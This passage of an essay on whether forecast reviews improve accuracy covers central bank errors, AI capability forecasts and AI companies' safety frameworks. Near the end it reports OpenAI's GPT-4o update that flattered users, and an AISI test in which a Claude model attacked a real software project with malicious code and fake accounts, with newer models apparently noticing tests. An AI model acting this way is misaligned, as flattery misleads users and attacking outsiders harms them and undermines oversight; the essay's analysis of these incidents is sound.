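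New data can also show that a forecast is probably wrong long before anyone can grade it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon, at 50% success, that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. One more doubling would reach her median, and almost ten months of the year remained. She decided that her forecast was much too conservative, although the estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

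## Whether reviews make later forecasts more accurate

Cotra replaced her forecast within two months, but a new forecast can be as wrong as the old one. It is hard to test whether reviews improve accuracy because organisations usually commission them after unusually bad periods. More ordinary periods usually follow, and errors then shrink whether or not anyone has learned anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

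Suppose that each year a forecaster has an 80% chance of a typical error of 1 percentage point and a 20% chance of one of 4 points, and that luck alone decides which occurs. The long-run average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6 points. If the forecaster's board orders a review after every 4-point year, the error in the following year will average 1.6 points, a fall of 60%. The same fall would occur without a review.

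In practice bad years tend to cluster, so the fall is smaller. If μ is the long-run average error, *e* is the error in the bad year and ρ is the correlation between error sizes in successive years, then

expected error next year = μ + ρ(*e* − μ).

With ρ = 0.5, the expected error in the example is 2.8 points, which is still a 30% improvement. Only a larger improvement would be evidence that the review helped.

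The Bank of England's one-year inflation forecasts became more accurate before it invited Bernanke to review its methods, so his review cannot explain the improvement. The November 2021 forecast was 7.4 percentage points too low, while the November 2022 forecast was 1.0 point too high. A chart of errors before and after his report would still make the review appear to have worked.

### Calmer times, revised data and simultaneous reforms

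Forecast errors also shrink when the world becomes easier to predict. Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, report that the British Treasury's annual inflation forecasts missed by an average of 3.02 percentage points in the 1970s and 0.65 points in 1993–96. But average inflation had fallen from 13.85% to 2.68%. As a share of inflation, the average error went from 22% to 24%, so the forecasts had not improved by that measure.

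The American economy became much steadier after the mid-1980s. Giannone and Surico (2005) found that forecasters, including the Federal Reserve's staff, lost much of their advantage over naive forecasts during that period. When less is changing, a forecast of no change is harder to beat. A reviewer would probably have seen progress in those years by looking only at the size of the errors, but decline by looking only at accuracy relative to naive forecasts.

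The same forecasts can seem more accurate after statisticians revise the official data. Fildes and Stekler cite evaluations of American growth forecasts for 1971–76. The mean absolute error was 1.86 points when measured against the data available in 1976, and 1.55 points, or 17% lower, when measured against the revised data available in 1985. A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use data that statisticians have had equally long to revise for both periods.

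Reforms also tend to happen close together. The Bank of England adopted the COMPASS model in 2011, changed many of its procedures after Stockton's review of 2012, and began publishing an unemployment forecast in 2013. The IEO, the Bank's internal evaluation unit, wrote in 2015 that it was too soon to judge the effect of Stockton's reforms. In *The Monetary Policy Committee's response to the Independent Evaluation Office evaluation*, the Committee agreed and suggested repeating the evaluation in a few years. It also announced more changes, including more statistical models and regular tests for bias.

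### The Bank of England before and after 2015

The IEO's evaluation and the Bank's 2026 report together allow a rough before-and-after comparison. These are the average errors in percentage points, where a negative figure means the forecasts were too high. The first column leaves out 2008 and 2009.

| Forecast | 1997–2014 | 2015–19 | 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, one year ahead | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
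| Unemployment, two years ahead | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Wage growth, one year ahead | −0.4 | −0.5 | +2.7 |
| Wage growth, two years ahead | −0.9 | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | +0.3 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Inflation, two years ahead | +0.5 | +0.1 | +3.9 |

The unemployment forecasts were too high both before and after the 2015 evaluation. The bias in three-year-ahead forecasts shrank from −1.0 in 2015–19 to −0.1 in 2022–25, but the later figure comes from very few forecasts.

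This does not mean that the IEO's finding was useless. Suppose the Bank had lowered all its one-year forecasts from 2015 onward by the average error the IEO had found, 0.41 points for unemployment and 0.40 for wage growth. If *b* is the bias in the later period and *c* is the earlier average error, the corrected forecasts would have had

new RMSE² = old RMSE² − *b*² + (*b* − *c*)².

| One-year forecast | Actual RMSE | RMSE with the correction |
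|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 2015–19 | 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Unemployment, 2022–25 | 0.7 | about 0.6 |
| Wage growth, 2015–19 | 0.9 | about 0.8 |
| Wage growth, 2022–25 | 3.1 | about 3.5 |

The correction would have improved the unemployment forecasts in both periods and the wage forecasts until the economy changed. The IEO had found a lasting bias in the unemployment forecasts, and the Bank of England did not remove it. The Bank had some reason to hesitate, because its 2015 evaluation found that the bias was no longer statistically significant without the years before 2001. The evaluators recommended showing staff a bias-adjusted forecast next to the main one to challenge their judgement. That seems wiser than an automatic correction, since the correction stopped helping with wages when the economy changed.

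Whether the wage errors changed sign depends on how we measure wages. Subtracting the average inflation error from the average wage error gives a rough figure for real wages, or what pay will buy. Two years ahead, the Bank overestimated real wage growth by about 1.4 points in 1997–2014, 0.9 in 2015–19 and 0.8 in 2022–25. The nominal wage error changed sign only because the Bank underestimated inflation by more than it overestimated real wage growth. Kanngiesser and Willems, who measured real wages directly, also found that the Bank had tended to overestimate their growth since 2011. The pattern is less consistent one year ahead, where the rough figures are −0.7, −0.4 and +0.8. Still, a reviewer who saw only the nominal figures might conclude that the Bank had overcorrected an old fault, when much of that fault remained in the two-year forecasts.

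### Signs that the Bank did improve

The comparison with outside forecasters is more favourable to the Bank. In 2015 the IEO found that the Bank's unemployment forecasts compared poorly with those of private forecasters and other central banks. The Bank of England reports that, over 2015–25, outside forecasters' errors in predicting unemployment one to three years ahead were 10–20% larger than its own. Both were forecasting the same labour market, so changes in its volatility can't easily explain the Bank's relative improvement. The Bank's two-year inflation forecasts also went from less accurate than outsiders' to about as accurate.

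This is the best evidence that the Bank became better at forecasting, but it is hard to say why. The first evaluation compared the Bank mostly with individual forecasters, and the second compared it with an average of them. The IEO had also noticed the unemployment forecasts improving before it published any advice. They may have improved because the Committee began to publish and formally agree an unemployment forecast in 2013, as part of its response to Stockton. If so, the improvement would be evidence that the earlier Stockton review helped. The improvement could also be regression to the mean, because some of the largest errors in the IEO's sample came from its first few years.

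*How forecasts evolve*, a study of growth forecasts, found that from 1998 to 2005 the Bank could have done better by relying less on its own earlier forecasts and more on the latest official estimates of GDP. There were tentative signs that it had reacted more promptly since 2001. Pagan published his review only in 2003, so the change seems to have started without his advice. It may not have lasted, since Stockton and Bernanke both later complained that the Bank changed its forecasts too gradually.

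Comparing the Bank's accuracy with that of outside forecasters may also understate the value of its reviews, because those forecasters can read a published review and correct the same faults in their own models. If everyone improves equally, the Bank's relative accuracy stays the same.

### The longer record

Economists have examined their forecasts for more than half a century, so if the benefits of review added up to much, forecasts ought to have become more accurate over that time. In 1999, Fildes and Stekler called it "still an open question" whether forecasts had improved. One study found that the University of Michigan model's errors in forecasting growth shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1980s, relative to how much growth varied. A study of 13 European countries found no improvement after a similar adjustment. British studies had conflicting results.

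Whether forecasts appear to have improved can depend heavily on when the data end, as two studies of German forecasts show. *Has the accuracy of german macroeconomic forecasts improved?* (2003) examined one-year forecasts of growth and inflation for 1967–2001 by three German groups and the OECD. It found that absolute errors had shrunk but relative accuracy had not improved. Heilemann and Stekler (2013), in *Has The Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, extended the data to 2010 and found that the modest gains of the 1980s and 1990s had disappeared and accuracy had returned to its 1970s level.

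The 2008 financial crisis gave forecasters good reason to examine their methods. The University of Hamburg's *Has Macroeconomic Forecasting Changed after the Great Recession?* (2019) describes a comparison of forecasts from 14 German institutions before and after the crisis. Numerical accuracy hardly changed, and the forecasts did slightly worse on some qualitative measures. According to Döpke and his coauthors, the OECD responded to the crisis by rethinking its practice and paying more attention to global financial developments. This is a kind of learning, but it doesn't show that the OECD's forecasts became more accurate.

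New Zealand's central bank has reviewed its forecasts with unusual regularity. NZIER's *Assessing forecast performance* (2016) lists reviews in 2002, 2006, 2009 and 2016. The 2016 review found that the bank had recently forecast inflation better than other forecasters. This is encouraging, but the bank may already have been good at forecasting before the reviews began. In Bernanke's later comparison of central banks, the bank's inflation errors were in the middle of the range both in 2015–19 and during the inflation surge.

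The OBR continued to overestimate productivity growth, but by less. The rate it assumed around 2015 was about 1.6 percentage points above actual growth in the 2010s. The rate it adopted in 2017 was 0.8 points above actual growth in 2020–24, though the pandemic makes the second figure hard to interpret.

Forecasters can also overcorrect after a miss. American economists badly misjudged the recession of 1973–75, which followed a jump in oil prices. When oil prices jumped again in 1978–79, many predicted a recession that did not start when they expected. Fildes and Stekler suggest that these economists were trying not to repeat their earlier mistake. A reviewer who counted only missed recessions, and not premature predictions of one, would have called this an improvement.

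### Experiments on feedback and training

Experiments avoid most of these difficulties, because researchers can decide at random who receives help. In a study George Benson and Dilek Önkal published in 1992, people gave probabilities for the results of football games over several sessions. Learning the results improved their forecasts very little. People who were also told how well calibrated they had been became better calibrated, in one step rather than gradually. This suggests that an analysis of past forecasts helps forecasters more than the results alone, though calibration is only one part of accuracy.

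The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, ran much larger trials. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported on the first two years, in which they randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and to work alone or in teams. Both probability training and teamwork improved accuracy. Welton Chang and his colleagues followed the training for four years and reported in 2016 that a tutorial of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with an untrained group. An improvement of that size would change a score of 0.20 to between about 0.178 and 0.188.

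This trial is strong evidence that people can learn to forecast better, but weaker evidence that reviews help them do so. The tutorial advised forecasters to examine their past forecasts, but it also taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and consider other viewpoints, and the trial could not isolate the effect of each piece of advice. The volunteers also answered many questions, most of which closed within months.

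Research on after-action reviews, in which people discuss a task they have just finished and how to do it better, comes closer to testing reviews themselves. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. They found that reviews improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, which they put at about 25%. If performance follows a normal distribution, a randomly chosen participant who had a review would outperform one who had not about 68% of the time. In 2021 Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur combined 61 studies and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

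Those effects are large, but they come mostly from tasks such as simulated missions and medical emergencies. A team that handles an emergency badly can usually see what went wrong and try again soon, which a forecaster who gave AGI a median date of 2035 cannot do. I expect reviews to improve forecasting accuracy much less, and the 6–11% from the tournament is a more realistic guide.

Feedback is even weaker for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 4%. On average, four will happen instead of two. But even if 2% is right, four or more will happen about 14% of the time. The forecaster could therefore see twice as many events as expected and not know whether to change anything. For catastrophes, reviewers will have to rely on intermediate events that happen more often.

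### Cotra's forecasts in March and August

Cotra reviewed her 2026 forecast while the year was still in progress, which AI forecasters rarely do. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, explains how she had chosen 24 hours as her median for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this slightly because progress might recently have sped up. By March she was guessing more than 100 hours.

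Going from 20 hours to 24 is about a quarter of a doubling, while going from 24 to 100 is about two doublings. Her January adjustment was therefore in the right direction but, if the March guess is right, far too small. She had also underestimated progress in *Biological Anchors*, where she expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they did.

The March forecast could have been an overreaction, since a surprisingly high measurement is often partly luck and METR's estimate was very uncertain. But Cotra also relied on other evidence. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. If it can't,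 nobody will be able to tell whether her review made this forecast more accurate, which is a more serious problem than a possible overreaction.

In January Cotra had also chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and given AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her assessment as of 13 August:

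| Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not yet |
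| Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not yet |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal | Arguably done |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her conclusion depends mostly on how easily AI passed some of the tests, especially in mathematics, and how close it seemed to passing others. The number of completed tasks does not show a difference that large. On a generous reading, AI had done three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by August. If each unfinished task's chance of being done stayed the same from week to week, her probabilities would imply about 3.1 easier tasks and 0.6 harder ones by then. AI abilities build up over time, so perhaps we should expect fewer by that date, which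 would make the results slightly faster than forecast.

Grading predictions early can also mislead forecasters. A prediction that something will happen by December can come true in May, but it cannot fail until the end of December. A forecaster who reviews only the predictions already settled will therefore see mostly early successes, and may decide that everything is moving faster than expected. Cotra avoided this by assessing all ten predictions. She also asked two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and reported a case where they disagreed.

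She did not automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which probably made them easier for AI too. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Several other forecasters thought this was too high, but by March it seemed about right to her again.

### Eight years of the State of AI Report

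The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, has a longer record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. The report has graded 69 so far, giving half credit for partial successes.

| Year of prediction | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
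| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |

There is no sign of improvement. The average score was 58% for predictions from 2018–21 and 56% for those from 2022–25. With so few predictions, the difference has a standard error of roughly 12 percentage points, so a modest improvement or decline could easily go unnoticed.

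The grading may also have become stricter. According to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the report predicted in 2021 that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters. It counted this as a hit, although the model it cited reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. It also counted a prediction that agents would surpass people in complex games as a hit because researchers had made progress toward this. Both look like partial hits under the report's present rules. Regrading them would lower the score for 2018–21 to 55%, which still leaves the record flat.

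The rules also forbid changing a prediction's wording after publication, but the forecasters mention an exception in their own notes. They had predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips. In the 2024 edition, they broadened this to include building one, then counted the prediction as a hit. They deserve credit for publishing enough detail for readers to notice such changes.

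Of the 23 misses, 22 were events that had not happened by the deadline. The exception was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline, but it more than doubled to $3 billion. The forecasters conclude that their main fault is timing. In 2018, for example, they expected access to Asian chipmakers to become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, and it took until about 2022. But nearly all their predictions say that something new will happen, so nearly all their misses have to be events that didn't happen in time. I would class five of the predictions as expecting little change, such as NVIDIA's rivals failing to weaken it. Four of those were hits and one was a partial hit.

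The authors repeated some mistakes in a new form. They wrongly predicted a takeover of an AI chip start-up in 2021, then the closure or cheap sale of one in 2022. They also wrongly predicted a breakout video game built on generative AI in 2024. A year later they made a bolder prediction, that such a game would be the most watched on the streaming site Twitch, and were wrong again.

The authors' next score may rise largely because they have changed subjects. Their July 2026 analysis found that they had done worst on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, and on hardware, at 44%. None of the nine predictions they have since made for 2027 is in those categories. If their old success rates in the other categories continue, this change alone would raise their expected score from 59% to about 67%. Avoiding subjects they can't predict may be sensible, but the resulting rise wouldn't show that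 they had become better forecasters. They could separate the effect of changing subjects from any improvement in skill by attaching a probability to each prediction and comparing their scores with those of other forecasters on the same questions.

### A study that would settle the question

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a written forecast review. A good test would need a large group of forecasters and many questions that resolve quickly. For example, a forecasting platform could ask its users 100 questions about AI that resolve within three months, then randomly assign the users to three groups. Users in the first group would see only the answers. Those in the second would also see their own scores and a calibration chart. Those in the third would see all of this and would also have to write a review of their largest misses and commit to a change in method. All three groups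 would then answer the same new questions for a year.

Random assignment would keep regression to the mean from biasing the comparison, because every group would contain a similar share of people who had just had bad luck. Giving every group the same questions would remove differences in difficulty. Comparing the second and third groups matters most, because it would show whether finding causes improves accuracy more than knowing one's score alone.

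The number of forecasters needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of forecasters' average scores and *d* is the difference the study should detect. The two numbers in the first bracket give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the average Brier score is 0.20, *s* is 0.05 and the review improves scores by 8%, or 0.016, each group needs about 150 people. That is well within reach of a large platform.

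A single organisation can't randomly split itself into groups, but it can keep its old model running after it adopts a new one and compare the two models' forecasts with each new result. If the change reduces the typical error by 10%, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, it would take about 76 forecasts, or 19 years of forecasting one quarter ahead, for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

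Organisations can shorten this wait by pooling results across many quantities or with other forecasters, though correlated errors add less information. AI forecasters have an advantage because they can ask dozens of short-term questions every quarter about benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. The AI Futures Project, which moved its forecast dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, could compare its April 2025 model with its current one each time METR publishes a new time horizon. This would take little effort, but it would test only the models' short-run predictions.

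## Reviewing missed risk predictions at AI companies

AI companies decide when to add safeguards partly by predicting when a model will reach a capability threshold, how it will behave after release, and whether safeguards will stop people who try to get around them. Companies often don't write these predictions down. For example, a company that releases a model with no special protection against biological misuse is predicting that the model can't give much help to someone building a weapon.

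Written predictions can also be hard to grade. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting a standard for chemical and biological weapons, but cannot guarantee it. The standard requires a strong argument that its models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A reviewer in 2028 would struggle to mark the prediction right or wrong because Anthropic gives no probability and no measure of "significantly".

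### Forecasts in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that explains what they will do as their models become more dangerous. None of the risk assessment processes in the current frameworks requires staff to write down a forecast and later compare it with the result, though two of the companies used to come closer to requiring this.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigned one team to forecast changes in catastrophic risk and send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. In a hypothetical example, the team finds a better way of prompting a model and projects that its hacking ability will reach the "critical" level within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until safeguards are ready. The framework did not ask the team to check its old forecasts, but someone else could have used the monthly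 reports to do so.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 version, omits the monthly report. It still relies on forecasts. For instance, it requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI expects to reach critical ability, but it doesn't require anyone to record when OpenAI expects this to happen.

A real case in 2026 came with much less notice than the invented one. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public quickly. But a reviewer would also want to know what the company had expected of Astra before the tests, and the framework does not require it to keep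 that information.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required staff to make informal forecasts whenever they fully tested a model. They had to predict how much widely available techniques for getting more out of a model would improve, and how well the model would do on the same tests in the next round. These forecasts would have been unusually easy to review, because staff would repeat the tests anyway. Anthropic said it would try to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk. The main sections of the July 2026 version no longer mention these forecasts.

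Anthropic had found such forecasts difficult from the start. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests that would warn the company while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. In a review of the policy's first year, published in October 2024 and included in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that the tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. Staff had used rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal at the time but that the company might need quantitative predictions later, and it changed the policy to note the problem.

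How long such a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows, which also has to be forecast. At 3.6-fold a year, the rate Cotra assumed in 2020, a sixfold buffer lasts about 17 months (ln 6 / ln 3.6 years). At the 10.7-fold rate that Scott Alexander reported, it lasts nine months. A company that made Cotra's mistake would have about half as long to prepare as it thought.

Anthropic's current policy does more to make the company review its past decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must cover changes in its safeguards since the previous report and any safety goals it missed. The report must also discuss whether certain decisions to use new models inside the company still look reasonable in light of later information. This is close to a forecast review, but the policy doesn't require the company to include the predictions behind those decisions.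 About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The check excludes "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that Anthropic complied even if its risk estimates were badly wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous. They are meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the company's next full assessment of it. Each threshold therefore implies a prediction that a model scoring below it will not become dangerous before the next assessment. Google DeepMind may test more often or move its thresholds if fast progress makes the safety buffer too small. It could learn how well the thresholds work by counting the models that triggered an alert too early and those that became dangerous without triggering one, but its risk assessment process does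 not include this step.

The European Union has encouraged companies to give dates. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with that code. It gives no such timelines, although it is only the public summary of a fuller document. It commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. These conditions serve the same purpose as a central bank's conditioning assumptions, because a reviewer could later check which ones had changed.

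Companies also keep changing the thresholds they would be forecasting. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic issued nine versions of its own framework between September 2023 and July 2026. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. The new definition may well be an improvement, but a forecast made in April would need to be judged by the one in force at the time.

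### Warnings that prevent the harm

Like a central bank, an AI company that acts on a warning may prevent the predicted harm, so the absence of harm does not show that the warning was wrong. The Bank of England can use decades of data to estimate how much inflation its interest rate rises prevented, but an AI company adding a new safeguard to a new model has no such history.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, the chance of serious harm within a year is 20% without safeguards and 2% with them. If it isn't, there will be no harm either way. After a year without harm, the probability that the model was dangerous is

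without safeguards: (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5) = 44%

with safeguards: (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5) = 49.5%.

If the predicted harm doesn't occur during a year when safeguards are in place, that is almost no evidence that the warning was mistaken. A company would be equally wrong to treat that year as a reason to remove the safeguards or to congratulate the people who gave the warning.

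Forecasters could abuse this argument, since they can always say that a harm did not occur because they had warned of it. To prevent this, a company can record the probability of harm with and without the safeguards, and say in advance what else it expects to see if the warning is right. For example, it might expect tests with the safeguards turned off to show that the model gives dangerous help, and monitoring to catch people asking for it. If neither happens, the warning was probably exaggerated.

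Blocked requests are weaker evidence than they seem. Some come from students or researchers with no bad intentions, and some would-be attackers would have failed even with the model's help. But people who know about the safeguards may never try, so the company will not see them. Misuse of a similar model without safeguards can provide a comparison, though that model's users may differ from the company's.

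### When one mistake costs more than the other

Underestimating a danger can do far more harm than overestimating it. A company should therefore act on probabilities well below 50%, but its forecasters should not exaggerate them.

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the expected loss if a dangerous model is released without safeguards, *C* the cost of the safeguards and *r* the share of the loss they prevent. Adding them is worthwhile on average when

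*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose *L* is $1 billion, and safeguards costing $20 million would prevent 80% of it. The company should add them if *p* is above 2.5%. It could also spend $50 million on delaying the model until it is sure that the danger is gone. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Decision | Expected cost | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1,000*p* | 50 | 200 |
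| Release with safeguards | 20 + 200*p* | 30 | 60 |
| Delay | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A forecaster who believes *p* is 5% should say 5%, and the company should add the safeguards. If the forecaster says 20% to be cautious, the company will delay the model and spend on average $20 million more than it needed to. The exaggeration does even more damage if managers know about it, because they may discount the figure too much or discount someone else's honest figure. If the company applies caution in the decision rule and not in the probability, a reviewer can check the probability and the rule separately.

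Of every 20 models that forecasters correctly give a 5% chance of being dangerous, about 19 will turn out to be harmless. If reviewers count all 19 as false alarms, they will push the company to wait until danger is likely, which in this example would be far too late. They should ask whether about one model in 20 really was dangerous, and whether the company had sensibly estimated the consequences of acting and of waiting. In practice a company will not have 20 comparable models, so it will need to pool these forecasts with predictions about less serious events.

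According to its governance framework, OpenAI has already treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

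The phrase "cannot rule out" is hard for a reviewer to assess because it could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and a model that later proves harmless is much more surprising in the second case. The phrase also makes a company's announcements hard for outsiders to predict, because they have to guess how cautious the company will be as well as what its model can do. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who forecast OpenAI's risk ratings faced that problem. A company could keep its cautious rule and write down a probability each time it applies the rule.

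### A forecast about virology

Experts on biological risk have made at least one large error of the kind that companies need to avoid. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI gained various abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

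Most participants did not expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped create the test, to compare AI with teams of experts. The results suggested that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could already match such a team. These forecasts, made only months earlier, were therefore at least five years too late.

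The prediction failed so quickly that some of the error was probably in participants' estimates of what existing models could do. The test was new, and many participants may not have known how well those models did on it. *AI 2027* made a similar mistake about uplift, where much of its error was in the starting estimate. Companies can avoid this mistake more easily than outsiders because they can test their latest model before they forecast the next one.

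The median expert estimated the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. When AI did match them, anyone who held these views should have either raised their estimate of the present risk to 1.5% or decided that the test meant less than they had thought. The second response is reasonable, since troubleshooting questions do not measure whether someone can grow a virus, obtain materials or avoid the police. But it should make forecasters doubt the 1.5% figure as well as the date.

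Waiting for the outcome will hardly help to choose between the two estimates. The chance of a decade with no such epidemic is 97% if the risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only 1.13 times as likely under the lower estimate. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. If companies and governments adopt these measures, a decade without an epidemic will be even weaker evidence about whether 1.5% was right. The experts were wrong about when AI would match the virologists, which was the only part of the forecast that anyone could check quickly.

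### OpenAI's over-flattering update

Companies have published more about failures in their models' behavior than about missed forecasts of what those models can do. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is a useful example of a review because it describes what the company knew before the launch.

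Automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery itself. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' vague unease, which it later called "the wrong call".

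OpenAI also offered a likely cause. It trains models partly with reward signals, which score answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more common. The update added a signal based on users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have done harm in combination. Its account does not report retraining the model with each change removed, which would have been a stronger test.

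OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely and user tests looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer a trial phase before a launch for users who wanted to give feedback.

The flattery test is the easiest of these changes to defend. OpenAI knew about the risk and had not measured it, which would have been a mistake even if the update had gone well. Giving more weight to testers' unease is harder to evaluate from one failure. Suppose testers had felt uneasy about ten earlier updates and nine had caused no trouble. A rule that blocked all ten would have stopped nine harmless updates, though it might still be worthwhile if the tenth was bad enough. OpenAI would have to review every launch testers had doubts about, including those nobody remembers,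 to find out how well those doubts predict problems.

### Replaying a test that went wrong

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. It went beyond the test and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anyone who runs a test under these conditions is predicting, at least implicitly, that the model will leave outsiders alone or that someone will stop it in time.

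In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute tested whether the model had attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Ignorance of the facts therefore seems not to have been the main cause. Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), describes the behaviour as "a severe form of dishonesty".

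A replay with one condition changed works like an error decomposition, but has the advantage that the company can rerun the real system. The Bank of England could rerun its model of the economy in 2021, but not the economy itself, whereas an AI company can put the actual AI model back into nearly the same situation hundreds of times. Repeated runs are necessary because the model's behavior varies. If a model attacks in 20% of runs, the company needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a change has cut the rate to 10%.

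The method has a weakness that economists do not face, because the model may suspect it is in a replay even if it is told that its target is real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone cannot show whether they became safer or better at noticing tests. A reviewer could look separately at the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspicion, though it might still have been suspicious.

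Having two organisations investigate also helped. The institute had run the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a motive to find the cause in the other's work. Readers can compare their accounts, which they can't do with OpenAI's review of the GPT-4o update.

### Results that are open to interpretation

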